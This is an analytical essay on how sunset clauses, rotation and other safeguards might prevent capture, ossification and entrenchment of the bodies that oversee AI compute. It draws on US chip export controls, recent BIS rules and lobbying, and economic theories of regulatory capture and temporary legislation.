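# Sunset clauses, rotation and other safeguards against entrenchment in the oversight of AI compute

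## What compute oversight bodies do and how they can go wrong

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence systems, along with the chips and datacenters that supply it. Compute governance regulates AI through this hardware, for example by limiting who may buy advanced chips or requiring developers to report very large training runs. Some proposals would also require a licence for those runs. The United States began its current restrictions on AI chip sales to China in October 2022. The European Union and some American states have since passed laws that single out AI models by the amount of compute used to train them.

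The officials who apply such rules hold power over a very valuable industry, and regulators in that position have often gone wrong. They can come to serve the firms they oversee, keep rules that technology has made obsolete, or continue after they are no longer needed. Lawmakers in older fields of regulation have tried several safeguards. A sunset clause ends a law, power or body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Rotation replaces the people or the agency overseeing a given firm. Other safeguards include fixed terms of office, compulsory reviews and the division of authority among several bodies. All of these can also do harm. For example, a sunset clause can end a good rule as well as a bad one.

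### Why chips and datacenters

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy, while compute requires physical chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for governing AI through compute, which rests on four properties. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Compute is excludable, since a government can keep chips from a buyer far more easily than it can keep algorithms from one. It is quantifiable, so rules can set numerical thresholds. Its supply chain is also narrow, with very few firms able to design the chips, build the machines that print them, or manufacture them.

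The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and American laws and bills repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 FLOP for a training run. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when Sastry and colleagues wrote, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second. If a developer gets 30 percent of that in practice, as they assume, 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours, or 40,000 chips running for a little over three months. A compute threshold (a number above which a rule applies) at that level does not affect ordinary computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that datacenter AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

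Oversight based on compute can miss important work that needs little of it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's models with a single chip and $200. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that very probably fell below the 10^26-operation threshold, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. Compute rules therefore become outdated faster than most rules, and somebody has to be able to change them.

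### Three functions and who performs them

Export controls determine which foreign buyers may have AI chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip handles. The H100 scores 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Above a set score, the seller needs a licence for certain destinations, and BIS reviews the application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can show something unusual, while under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale. The choice of review policy does much to determine how strict the controls are, and BIS can change it with a notice in the Federal Register.

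Licensing would require a developer to get permission before a large training run, or an operator before opening a large datacenter. At the end of 2026 it exists in the United States only in bills, and EU law does not require it. A BIS rule of 19 November 2026 is a partial exception. According to a law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires a seller to get a licence if it knows its chips will go into a datacenter that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. That is about 760 H100s, a small facility by current standards. Formally, BIS is still controlling the chip, but operators who already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence or face export restrictions, so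 to them the rule probably looks much like a permit requirement.

Monitoring and reporting rules require developers only to provide information. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives notifications from developers whose models pass 10^25 FLOP, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those who break the rules. California requires large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law, but there is no comparable federal statute. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft by two members of Congress, Obernolte and Trahan, would have federally licensed private auditors examine developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and would "federalize" state laws on model development.

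These functions should be kept apart because some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A late report can still arrive, but BIS cannot get back a chip that it wrongly allowed to go to a foreign military laboratory.

### Capture, ossification and entrenchment

Capture occurs when a regulator's decisions consistently favour the interests of those it regulates over the public's. It is hard to prove, because a decision that suits a firm may also be right. The current suspicion of capture in chip control concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive had come under scrutiny for ties to Megaspeed's former head. On 19 November 2026 House Democrats wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask what influence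 Nvidia had over the investigation, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Three days earlier, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) had said in a joint statement that Commerce opened the case in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, after which Justice took the lead. The departments announced no charges against the company. Their account neither confirms nor removes the suspicion, and even a proven favour in one case would not establish capture, which requires a pattern of such decisions.

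Ossification is the loss of a body's ability to change its rules when the facts change. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network fell outside its export rules, and it reaffirmed the advice in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice did little harm while nobody needed a licence for the hardware in question. From October 2022, however, it allowed Chinese companies to rent in a third country the chips they could no longer buy. BIS narrowed the exemption only in November 2026. Some of that four-year delay may have been due to policy or doubt about legal authority, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether BIS was unwilling or unable to act sooner.

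A rule, body or office-holder is entrenched when it has become hard to remove even though most of those entitled to decide want it gone. American compute policy has no clear case so far. The closest is the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that Commerce disowned in May 2025 but that stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026. BIS could have repealed it sooner, so the delay looks more like inertia than entrenchment. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill, would deliberately entrench its chip thresholds by freezing them for at least 24 months.

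A rule that lasts because people still want it is not entrenched. In November 2023 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. A new administration with quite different views on chip exports kept the requirement, and BIS confirmed it on 31 May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). A useful test for entrenchment is whether the people entitled to end a rule could do so through a routine decision. The new administration could have ended this one and chose to keep it. This kind of durability is useful because companies plan datacenters years ahead.

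### A record of reversals

Most American compute rules since 2023 have not lasted long, which doesn't fit well with the worry that such rules are hard to end.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule, ending the first federal attempt at monitoring after less than fifteen months.

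BIS published the diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licensing and put the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it.

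The replacement was slow to come. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, reviewed the press release. Commerce argued that it had only announced the first step of a rulemaking. GAO rejected that argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), finding that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect, that a blanket refusal to enforce it was itself a new rule, and that Commerce should have submitted that new rule to Congress.

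When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, it also unintentionally cast doubt on an older control. The diffusion rule had moved the November 2023 licence requirement from one section of the export regulations to another, as Holland & Knight (2026) explains, so exporters asked whether that requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did, but not until more than a year after the press release.

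Policy toward China also changed repeatedly in 2025, as *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes. In April the administration banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall below the existing limits, and by July it had reversed the ban. In December it said it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200, with the US Treasury collecting a 25 percent tariff.

The legal text followed on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For exports from the United States to China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The applicant has to certify a good deal:

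- American customers will not wait longer for their orders as a result.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- The buyer will screen remote users of the chips.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample before export.

According to Khawam, the White House adviser David Sacks argues for the change on the grounds that Chinese AI running on American chips preserves American leverage, while a ban would give the market to Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a more general justification in its announcement: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security." Critics doubted that anyone could check the certificates, since a buyer can move chips once they are inside China. Khawam also estimates that the cap of one half would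 still let in nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026.

Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200 chips had gone to China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, and Beijing had told companies to pause their orders. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals, so the shortfall does not seem to reflect reluctance at the top of BIS. In mid-November 2026 Nvidia stopped selling to China despite US approval, as Bloomberg reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A few days later the Treasury Secretary said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions,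 according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

The rule of 19 November 2026, which reaches datacenters, also formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, eighteen months after the press release. It restored earlier licence requirements and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Fixed terms or rotation inside BIS would have little effect on decisions that other offices make.

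So the individual rules change quickly, while the 2018 statute, the agency and the 2009 advisory opinion behind them remain. This turnover does not protect against capture. If one press release can shelve a worldwide licensing scheme, a firm that wants a rule gone has to persuade only a handful of people, and it can try again with every new administration. Safeguards that make rules easier to end address a problem that Washington has seldom had with chips. It has more often lacked a settled procedure for ending or changing rules and making clear what still applies.

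### The 2024 guardrails and their uptake

Sastry and colleagues anticipated some of this. They closed their 2024 paper with five guardrails for compute governance, written when the Biden order was a few months old:

1. Leave small-scale computing and non-AI chips out of it.
2. Build in privacy, by collecting little and by developing technology that can show compliance without exposing the data.
3. Use controls on compute only for harms so large that punishing someone afterwards would be no remedy.
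4. Review thresholds, lists of controlled technology and detection methods at least once a year, and ask whether the controls are achieving their purpose.
5. Surround every control with safeguards, in statute where possible. Some would limit what regulators may control or demand to know. Others are procedural: public comment on draft rules, protection for whistleblowers, inspectors general, judicial review, advisory boards and public reports.

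For the fourth, they pointed to the federal programme on dangerous pathogens and toxins, whose statute requires a review of the controlled list at least every two years.

Regulators have largely followed the first. The thresholds in force cover datacenter chips and very large models and do not affect consumers. The third has had some influence on drafting. Obernolte and Trahan limit "catastrophic risk" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Regulators have done less on privacy. Under the H200 rule, applicants must provide a plain list of remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, without any of the technology that Sastry and colleagues hoped for.

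At federal level, BIS revises its chip rules often but has no fixed timetable for doing so. California comes closer to a yearly review, since its law requires a state department to recommend changes to the key definitions every year. Statutory procedure is even weaker in export control, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take comments. BIS used the exemption for the H200 rule, which took effect the day it was published. The November rule also took effect on publication, with comments open until January 2027. Export control needs secrecy and speed because publishing a draft gives buyers time to stockpile, but secrecy and speed also make quiet favours possible. The whistleblower protections in the Obernolte and Trahan draft would help somewhat if Congress passed them.

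### Four questions for any safeguard

A duty to review a rule every year leaves much unspecified, including what happens if nobody does the review. Four questions cover most of what matters in a safeguard.

The reversion point is the state of the law that results if nobody acts. The diffusion rule had no sunset clause, so the scheme stayed on the books after it was disowned. With a sunset clause, it would have lapsed, perhaps along with the older licence requirement that BIS had folded into it.

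Delay helps some firms and hurts others. A chip maker loses sales every week its application sits in a queue, so it wants a quick decision. A datacenter operator renting chips to Chinese customers gained from every month that BIS left the 2009 opinion unchanged. The same firm may want speed in one proceeding and delay in the next, and a safeguard that adds a step helps whoever profits from waiting.

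An oversight body needs enough information and skilled staff to verify what applicants tell it. BIS expected the H200 rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, each with claims about American supply, foundry capacity and remote users that should be checked. Reviews, renewals and rotations also need the few people who understand the chips. An agency that cannot spare them will treat these processes as a formality or rely on the industry for its facts.

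Some lapses in oversight are harder to reverse than others. If a reporting duty lapses for six months, the government misses some training runs but can ask about them later. Chips exported during a similar lapse in a licence requirement may stay in a foreign datacenter for the rest of their working life.

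## How regulators are captured and why they stop adapting

The standard theory of capture comes from economics. Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a good that industries demand and politicians supply. An industry wants things only a government can provide, such as subsidies or limits on new competitors, and it can offer votes, campaign money and jobs in return. The public could in principle offer more, but consumers who each lose a few dollars a year to a bad rule have much less reason to organise than a handful of firms with millions at stake. Stigler's examples included state weight limits on trucks and licences for occupations, and he concluded that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although readers have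 associated him with it ever since.

The economist Sam Peltzman later softened the theory by allowing officials to balance several interests. He also noticed that a rule can serve the public and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples of drug approval, which costs more than many small innovators can afford, and the American banking reforms of 2010, which drove many smaller banks out of business. A licence for large training runs would probably have some of this effect, since the biggest developers could most easily afford the lawyers and auditors.

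### The supervisor model

Stigler's theory explains which groups win but does little to explain how a firm co-opts the official meant to oversee it. Jean Tirole modeled this in 1986, and Laffont and Tirole applied the model to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988). In their model, an agency supervises a firm and Congress decides policy. Congress lacks the time and expertise to study the firm, so it relies on the agency's reports. The agency sometimes discovers the truth about the firm and sometimes finds nothing. It can hide what it finds but cannot invent evidence.

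In the original case, the firm is a monopoly whose costs may be low or high. If its costs are low and Congress doesn't know this, Congress has to pay it partly as though they were high, and the firm keeps the difference, a gain called D. A firm with high costs has no low costs to conceal, so its D is zero.

The low-cost firm would share some of D with an official who kept quiet, but favours are an inefficient way to pay people. Bribes carry the risk of prosecution, and many officials would feel uncomfortable about accepting even a legal favour. Laffont and Tirole assume that it costs the firm 1 + λ dollars to give the official something worth one dollar. The share of a favour that reaches the official is therefore k = 1/(1 + λ), and the most the firm can offer for silence is k × D. The official stays honest only if

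reward for reporting ≥ k × D.

Suppose an export official finds proof that a buyer will pass its chips to a banned user. Reporting it would cost the seller $40 million in profit. The seller can offer the official a job in two years' time. With the salary and legal risk included, each dollar of value to the official costs the seller $20, so k is 1/20. Reporting must therefore be worth at least $2 million to the official, and no civil service pays bonuses that large. If tougher ethics laws raised the seller's cost to $400 per dollar, a reward of $100,000 would be enough. The same reward would be enough with k still at 1/20 if the seller had only $2 million at stake.

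Laffont and Tirole expect Congress to rely heavily on reducing the stakes of collusion. In their model, it offers the firm a weaker incentive to cut costs, which shrinks the profit from posing as a high-cost producer. The firm then produces less efficiently and its customers pay more, even though no bribe changes hands. Laffont and Tirole therefore describe actual collusion as the tip of an iceberg, whose larger part is all the rules that exist only because collusion is possible.

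This result helps explain why regulators stop adapting. Laffont and Tirole measure an agency's discretion by how much policy changes in response to its reports. If BIS refused every chip above a fixed TPP score, whatever its staff knew about the buyer, a seller would gain nothing from an official's silence about that buyer. The rule would be hard to corrupt, but it would also not respond to new facts. Case-by-case review, which BIS adopted for the H200 in January 2026, can respond to new facts but is easier to corrupt. A legislature that fears capture therefore has a good reason to write rigid rules, and some apparent ossification may be the result of that choice.

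### Future jobs and long relationships

An official can't sue if the job a seller offered never appears. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows how a firm can make the promise believable without stating it. Unlike bribes, which have to stay secret, hiring is public, so if a firm regularly hires officials who were lenient, their successors will notice and expect the same reward. There is no agreement for an investigator to find, and the firm can say, often truthfully, that it hired the person for their knowledge. This works only if the firm is patient and deals with the agency often.

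Some evidence supports this account. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a 2018 study by Tabakovic and Wollmann, which found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later employed them. The difference shrank when something external, such as a recession, made hiring unlikely. Other inventors also cited those patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard. But officials can also win good private jobs by impressing employers with their toughness, and other studies fit that pattern. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms had, if anything, enforced the law slightly more aggressively, although those who joined Washington firms tended to be more lenient.

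For this reason De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional ban on later employment to a complete one. It would bar only officials who had reported no damaging evidence. In their model this removes the reward for silence while letting some expertise move into industry. But it also punishes honest officials whose cases happened to be clean, and there may be many of them in chip licensing.

In Martimort's *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999), capture grows out of repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group. De Chiara and Schwarz describe the model's aim as explaining why regulation becomes less efficient over time. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, this can be expressed as k rising as the relationship lengthens. Neither side can enforce a first favour, but after years of dealings each has something to lose by cheating, so less of a favour's value is lost to mistrust.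 If k doubles, the reward needed to keep the official honest doubles too. A legislature that expects this will want to reduce the stakes further, which makes policy even less responsive to what the agency finds. The theory therefore predicts that an agency will start out vigorous and become friendlier to industry and more rigid over time.

People in regulated industries had the same idea long before economists did. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. The older the commission got, he wrote, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things".

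### What counts as proof

Scholars have quoted Olney's letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it shows only what one interested lawyer predicted. They think that researchers diagnose capture far too readily, and they propose three requirements for anyone who alleges it:

1. A statement of what the public interest requires, specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong.
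2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that an industry benefits from a rule isn't enough to prove capture, because almost every rule benefits somebody. Showing that the industry had a motive isn't enough either. Carpenter and Moss give the example of the American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule's stability could equally reflect inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support. They consider the agency that once controlled entry into the airline business the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture,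 but even there they find proof of industry action and intent elusive.

They admit that their strict demand for proof of intent will miss some real cases. It is especially likely to miss what James Kwak, a contributor to their book, calls cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's assumptions through constant contact and may not realise it. A firm can benefit from those assumptions without having done anything to create them.

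Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture the public still benefits from the regulation, though less than it should, while under strong capture the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. Stigler's followers tended to assume strong capture and recommended deregulation. But firms can also capture an agency to loosen its rules or weaken their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. If sellers captured AI chip controls, it would most likely be in this way, since they want fewer licence requirements. Abolishing the controls would then give the sellers what they wanted.

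### Whether agencies last and harden

The life-cycle theory assumes that agencies survive long enough to decline. The classic evidence that they do comes from *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman. Of 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923, 148, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973. But his method missed every agency created after 1923 and terminated before 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) studied agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 percent had been terminated, with changes of political control among the main causes.

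Lewis's figure is the better guide to whether a new compute regulator would survive, because it includes agencies that died young. Both figures depend on what counts as a death. For example, BIS was called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002, and the change of name made little difference to exporters. Survival also doesn't show that an agency has been captured, since it may last for decades because it is useful.

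The law professor Thomas McGarity gave the usual explanation for ossification in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). Courts, Congress and the White House had demanded more analysis before an agency could issue a rule, so agencies avoided making rules, hesitated to reopen old ones and resorted to informal guidance. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this claim in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), using Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990. The department kept issuing many rules, and fairly quickly, as the procedures accumulated. This is evidence against a general breakdown in rulemaking, but it covers only one department, and a count of finished rules leaves out those that officials never attempted.

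McGarity's explanation fits BIS badly. Export controls are exempt from the usual duty to consult on draft rules, so the consultation process can't have been the main reason BIS took four years to narrow its 2009 advice on remote computing. Disagreement within the government, doubts about legal authority and pressure from firms that profited from the gap are all more likely reasons, and removing procedural steps would fix none of them.

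### Chip makers as a regulated industry

Sastry and colleagues count the narrow supply chain among the advantages of governing AI through compute. By Stigler's reasoning it is also a hazard, because a few very rich companies can organise far more easily than the public that bears the risk. Two more concerns follow from the supervisor model. BIS depends on sellers for much of what it knows about chips, foreign competitors and customers, and evidence supplied by industry similarly shaped the computer controls of the 1990s. Its licensing staff also have skills that chip and AI companies would pay well for.

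A study like the one on patent examiners could test whether those jobs affect licensing decisions. It would need records of which officers approved which licences and who later employed them. Outside researchers can't do this study because the 2018 export control act generally keeps licence applications confidential, but an inspector general could.

Lobbying is the part that outsiders can see, and there has been plenty of it. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version of the annual defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the act would restrict competition to solve a nonexistent problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the act even more damaging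 to the United States than the diffusion rule. Microsoft, which buys huge numbers of AI chips and would have gained priority, supported it. The White House opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final defence bill in December. A month later, BIS's H200 rule included a milder version of the idea despite Nvidia's objections, requiring sellers to certify that exports would not delay American orders.

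The fight resumed over the next defence bill. A proposal from Senator Tom Cotton would require advanced chips to carry a location-tracking mechanism, and exporters to notify the government if chips were diverted. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026. The Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee agreed to include Cotton's proposal in the defence bill. On 3 September, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep it out. They argued that even the impression of growing government control over American technology was harmful, and that the bill would reinforce a perception that American products "cannot be trusted". Anthropic did not join the industry's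 campaign.

In the same letter, the industry groups opposed a bill by Senator Pete Ricketts on the machines that make chips. The bill would press allied governments to stop their suppliers from selling to chip makers in adversary countries, and would extend American licensing to those suppliers if the allies refused. The groups said this would harm diplomacy too. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, a Dutch firm that makes some of the machines, and Beijing has attacked these and similar measures as a threat to trade and supply chains.

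The dispute over tracking is more revealing under the supervisor model. With location data, the government would know where chips were without relying on the seller's account or on an official's willingness to pass on bad news. Laffont and Tirole find that an interest group has most power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, so a firm with diverted chips to hide would oppose the bill. A firm with nothing to hide might also oppose it, because foreign customers have reason to be wary of a chip that reports its position to Washington. If they bought from Huawei instead, the United States would lose both the sale and the information.

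None of this lobbying proves capture. The companies made their case to elected legislators, partly in public, and legislators need to hear from people who know what a rule would cost. The companies didn't always get their way. They were also divided, with sellers and buyers of chips split over GAIN, whereas Stigler described a united industry facing an unorganised public.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 is a stronger candidate for capture because it clearly moved policy toward what Nvidia wanted. But Carpenter and Moss also require a move away from the public interest, which is harder to show. If David Sacks is right that American chips in China preserve American leverage, the rule served both the public and Nvidia. It is also unclear how far Nvidia caused the change. The company sought access to China, but a president who wanted a trade agreement with Beijing might have allowed the sales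 anyway. The benefit to Nvidia was also small. According to Roll Call, H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Capture also has to be consistent, and the April 2025 ban on the H20 and the November 2026 rule on datacenters both went against chip sellers. The public evidence justifies an investigation but falls well short of supporting a finding of capture.

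### Capture from inside the state

Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of industry, but they allow that other interests can also capture a regulator. Estache and Martimort, in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, argue for treating a government as many separate bodies, each with its own constituency. A compute regulator could come to serve one of those bodies instead of the public. An intelligence service might want to keep a control because it yields useful information about foreign buyers, long after it has stopped slowing anyone's AI programme. A finance ministry might want exports approved for the revenue, and the 25 percent tariff on H200 sales gives the US Treasury that interest.

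Security agencies generally want tighter controls and chip makers looser ones, but Laffont and Tirole's model suggests that such opposing interests may not cancel each other out. The model includes local residents who suffer from a firm's pollution and want it to produce less. A poorly informed Congress offers the firm weak incentives, which lead to low output, so the residents as well as the firm gain when the regulatory agency hides what it knows. In this model, giving the residents more power increases the firm's profit. The result assumes that Congress can't shut the firm down, so it should be applied cautiously. With chips, the seller might similarly prefer silence about diverted shipments, while the security agency might prefer silence about controls that no longer work. Secrecy makes the agency's silence easier to keep, because few legislators can check a classified assessment.

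Direction by elected leaders is harder to classify. A president is entitled to set export policy, and the Treasury's and the National Security Council's role in the November 2026 rule is not in itself a sign of capture. It would become one if licences regularly went to the governing party's friends, or if the government used reports on training runs to punish its critics. Where a single party controls the state, outsiders can seldom tell legitimate direction from capture. China's internet regulator answers to the Communist Party, and there is no independent court or opposition to object if the party's interest differs from the public's.

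Central control has sometimes corrected local capture in China. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local governments now value datacenters much as they valued steel mills, so a scheme that relied on local officials to monitor compute could have the same problem. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows in theory why splitting oversight among several regulators can make such collusion harder. A second regulator adds little, though, if it takes orders from the same party office as the first.

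## Sunset clauses: how they work and what renewal reviews have achieved

If regulators grow friendlier to industry over time, one remedy is to give them an end date. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), the political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed a limit of five to ten years on laws that create regulatory agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states had followed by 1981. Congress has never passed a general sunset law, but it has put expiry dates on many individual statutes, and some members have included them in bills on AI oversight.

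### The parts of a sunset clause

The simplest sunset clause ends a law on a set date, with no provision for renewal. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, thinks this suits emergencies such as pandemics, because legislators may grant wider powers if they know when those powers will end. Other sunset clauses let the legislature renew the law. Their drafters have to decide how long the first term lasts, who evaluates the law and by what criteria, what vote renews it, and whether a renewed law gets another fixed term or becomes permanent.

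Colorado law gives each licensing board an expiry date. Before that date, staff of the state's Department of Regulatory Agencies study the board and publish a report. The law requires them to consider, among other things, whether the public still needs the regulation, whether the conditions that led to it have changed, and whether something less restrictive would do. The legislature then either passes a bill to continue the board, often with amendments, or lets the board expire. An expired board has a year to wind up its affairs.

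Renewing a federal law takes a new statute, which the House, the Senate and the president must normally all approve. Bringing a bill to a vote in the Senate usually takes 60 of its 100 members.

Drafters need to plan what the law will be after expiry as carefully as they choose the expiry date. If a clause ends an agency but not its rules, firms may face requirements that nobody can apply or update, while ending only the rules leaves the agency's staff with nothing to enforce. Expiry can also bring an older law back into force, which may be stricter or looser than the one that ended.

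### Who gains the power to block

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement a decision requires. Suppose a law requires licences for very large training runs, and the House and Senate want to keep it but the president wants it gone. If the law is permanent, it survives because repeal needs the agreement of both chambers, and they refuse. If it has a sunset clause, the president can end it by refusing to sign a renewal. The clause changes the outcome even though all three hold the same views and nobody has learned anything new about training runs.

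| Veto players who want the law | Permanent law | Law with a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Survives | Survives |
| Two | Survives | Ends |
| One | Survives | Ends |
| None | Ends | Ends |

A sunset clause therefore moves the power to block from the law's defenders to its opponents. This helps when only one of the two chambers and the president still wants the law, but does harm when two of the three do. But two-thirds of both chambers can override a president, and an opponent who could block renewal may prefer to agree to it in exchange for changes.

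Chip controls complicate the example because Congress has delegated so much authority over them to the executive branch. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no end date and lets the executive branch loosen a chip rule by itself, as it did for the H200. A chip maker with the White House on its side therefore has little need of a sunset clause. A chip maker that had failed to persuade the White House would gain a good deal from a sunset clause, since it could stop the controls by persuading either chamber, or just 41 senators, to block renewal. A sunset clause would also give Congress more power over the president, who would have to ask Congress to renew the authority and might have to accept conditions.

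### Learning and easier agreement

The law professor Jacob Gersen made the main argument for sunsets in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A legislature that knows little about a risk can act at once by passing a temporary law, collect evidence while the law is in force, and decide again when it knows more. Gersen thinks this is especially useful for newly recognised risks, where legislators may overreact or do nothing. Compute thresholds fit his argument well. Legislators chose 10^26 operations before anyone had much experience of regulating by compute, and OpenAI's o1-mini soon showed how much such a figure could miss.

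A sunset clause can also make agreement possible. Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper showed how in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016), a mathematical model of parties who bargain repeatedly while circumstances change. In the model, each agreement stays in force until the parties agree on something else, so each party has to worry about being stuck with today's decision.

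In a hypothetical example, a security ministry and a trade ministry must both consent to a chip control. This year the control is worth 5 to the security ministry and 1 to the trade ministry. Next year there is an even chance that these values stay the same. Otherwise the danger recedes, and the control is worth 2 to the security ministry and −6 to the trade ministry.

Under a permanent rule, the security ministry would refuse to repeal the control next year even if the danger had receded. The trade ministry's expected value from agreeing now is

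1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × (−6) = −1.5.

If the trade ministry refuses now and consents next year only if the danger remains, it can expect ½ × 1 = 0.5. So it refuses, although both ministries would benefit from the control this year. With a one-year sunset, the trade ministry can let the control end if the danger recedes. Agreeing now then has an expected value of 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, so it agrees.

Dziuda and Loeper find that, under fairly mild conditions, an automatic sunset leaves the parties better off on average. But in their model a bad policy does harm only while it is in force, whereas a gap in export controls would have lasting effects. The result therefore supports sunsets more strongly for reporting duties than for export licensing. The model also omits lobbyists, who are central to the case against sunsets.

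### Paying for each renewal

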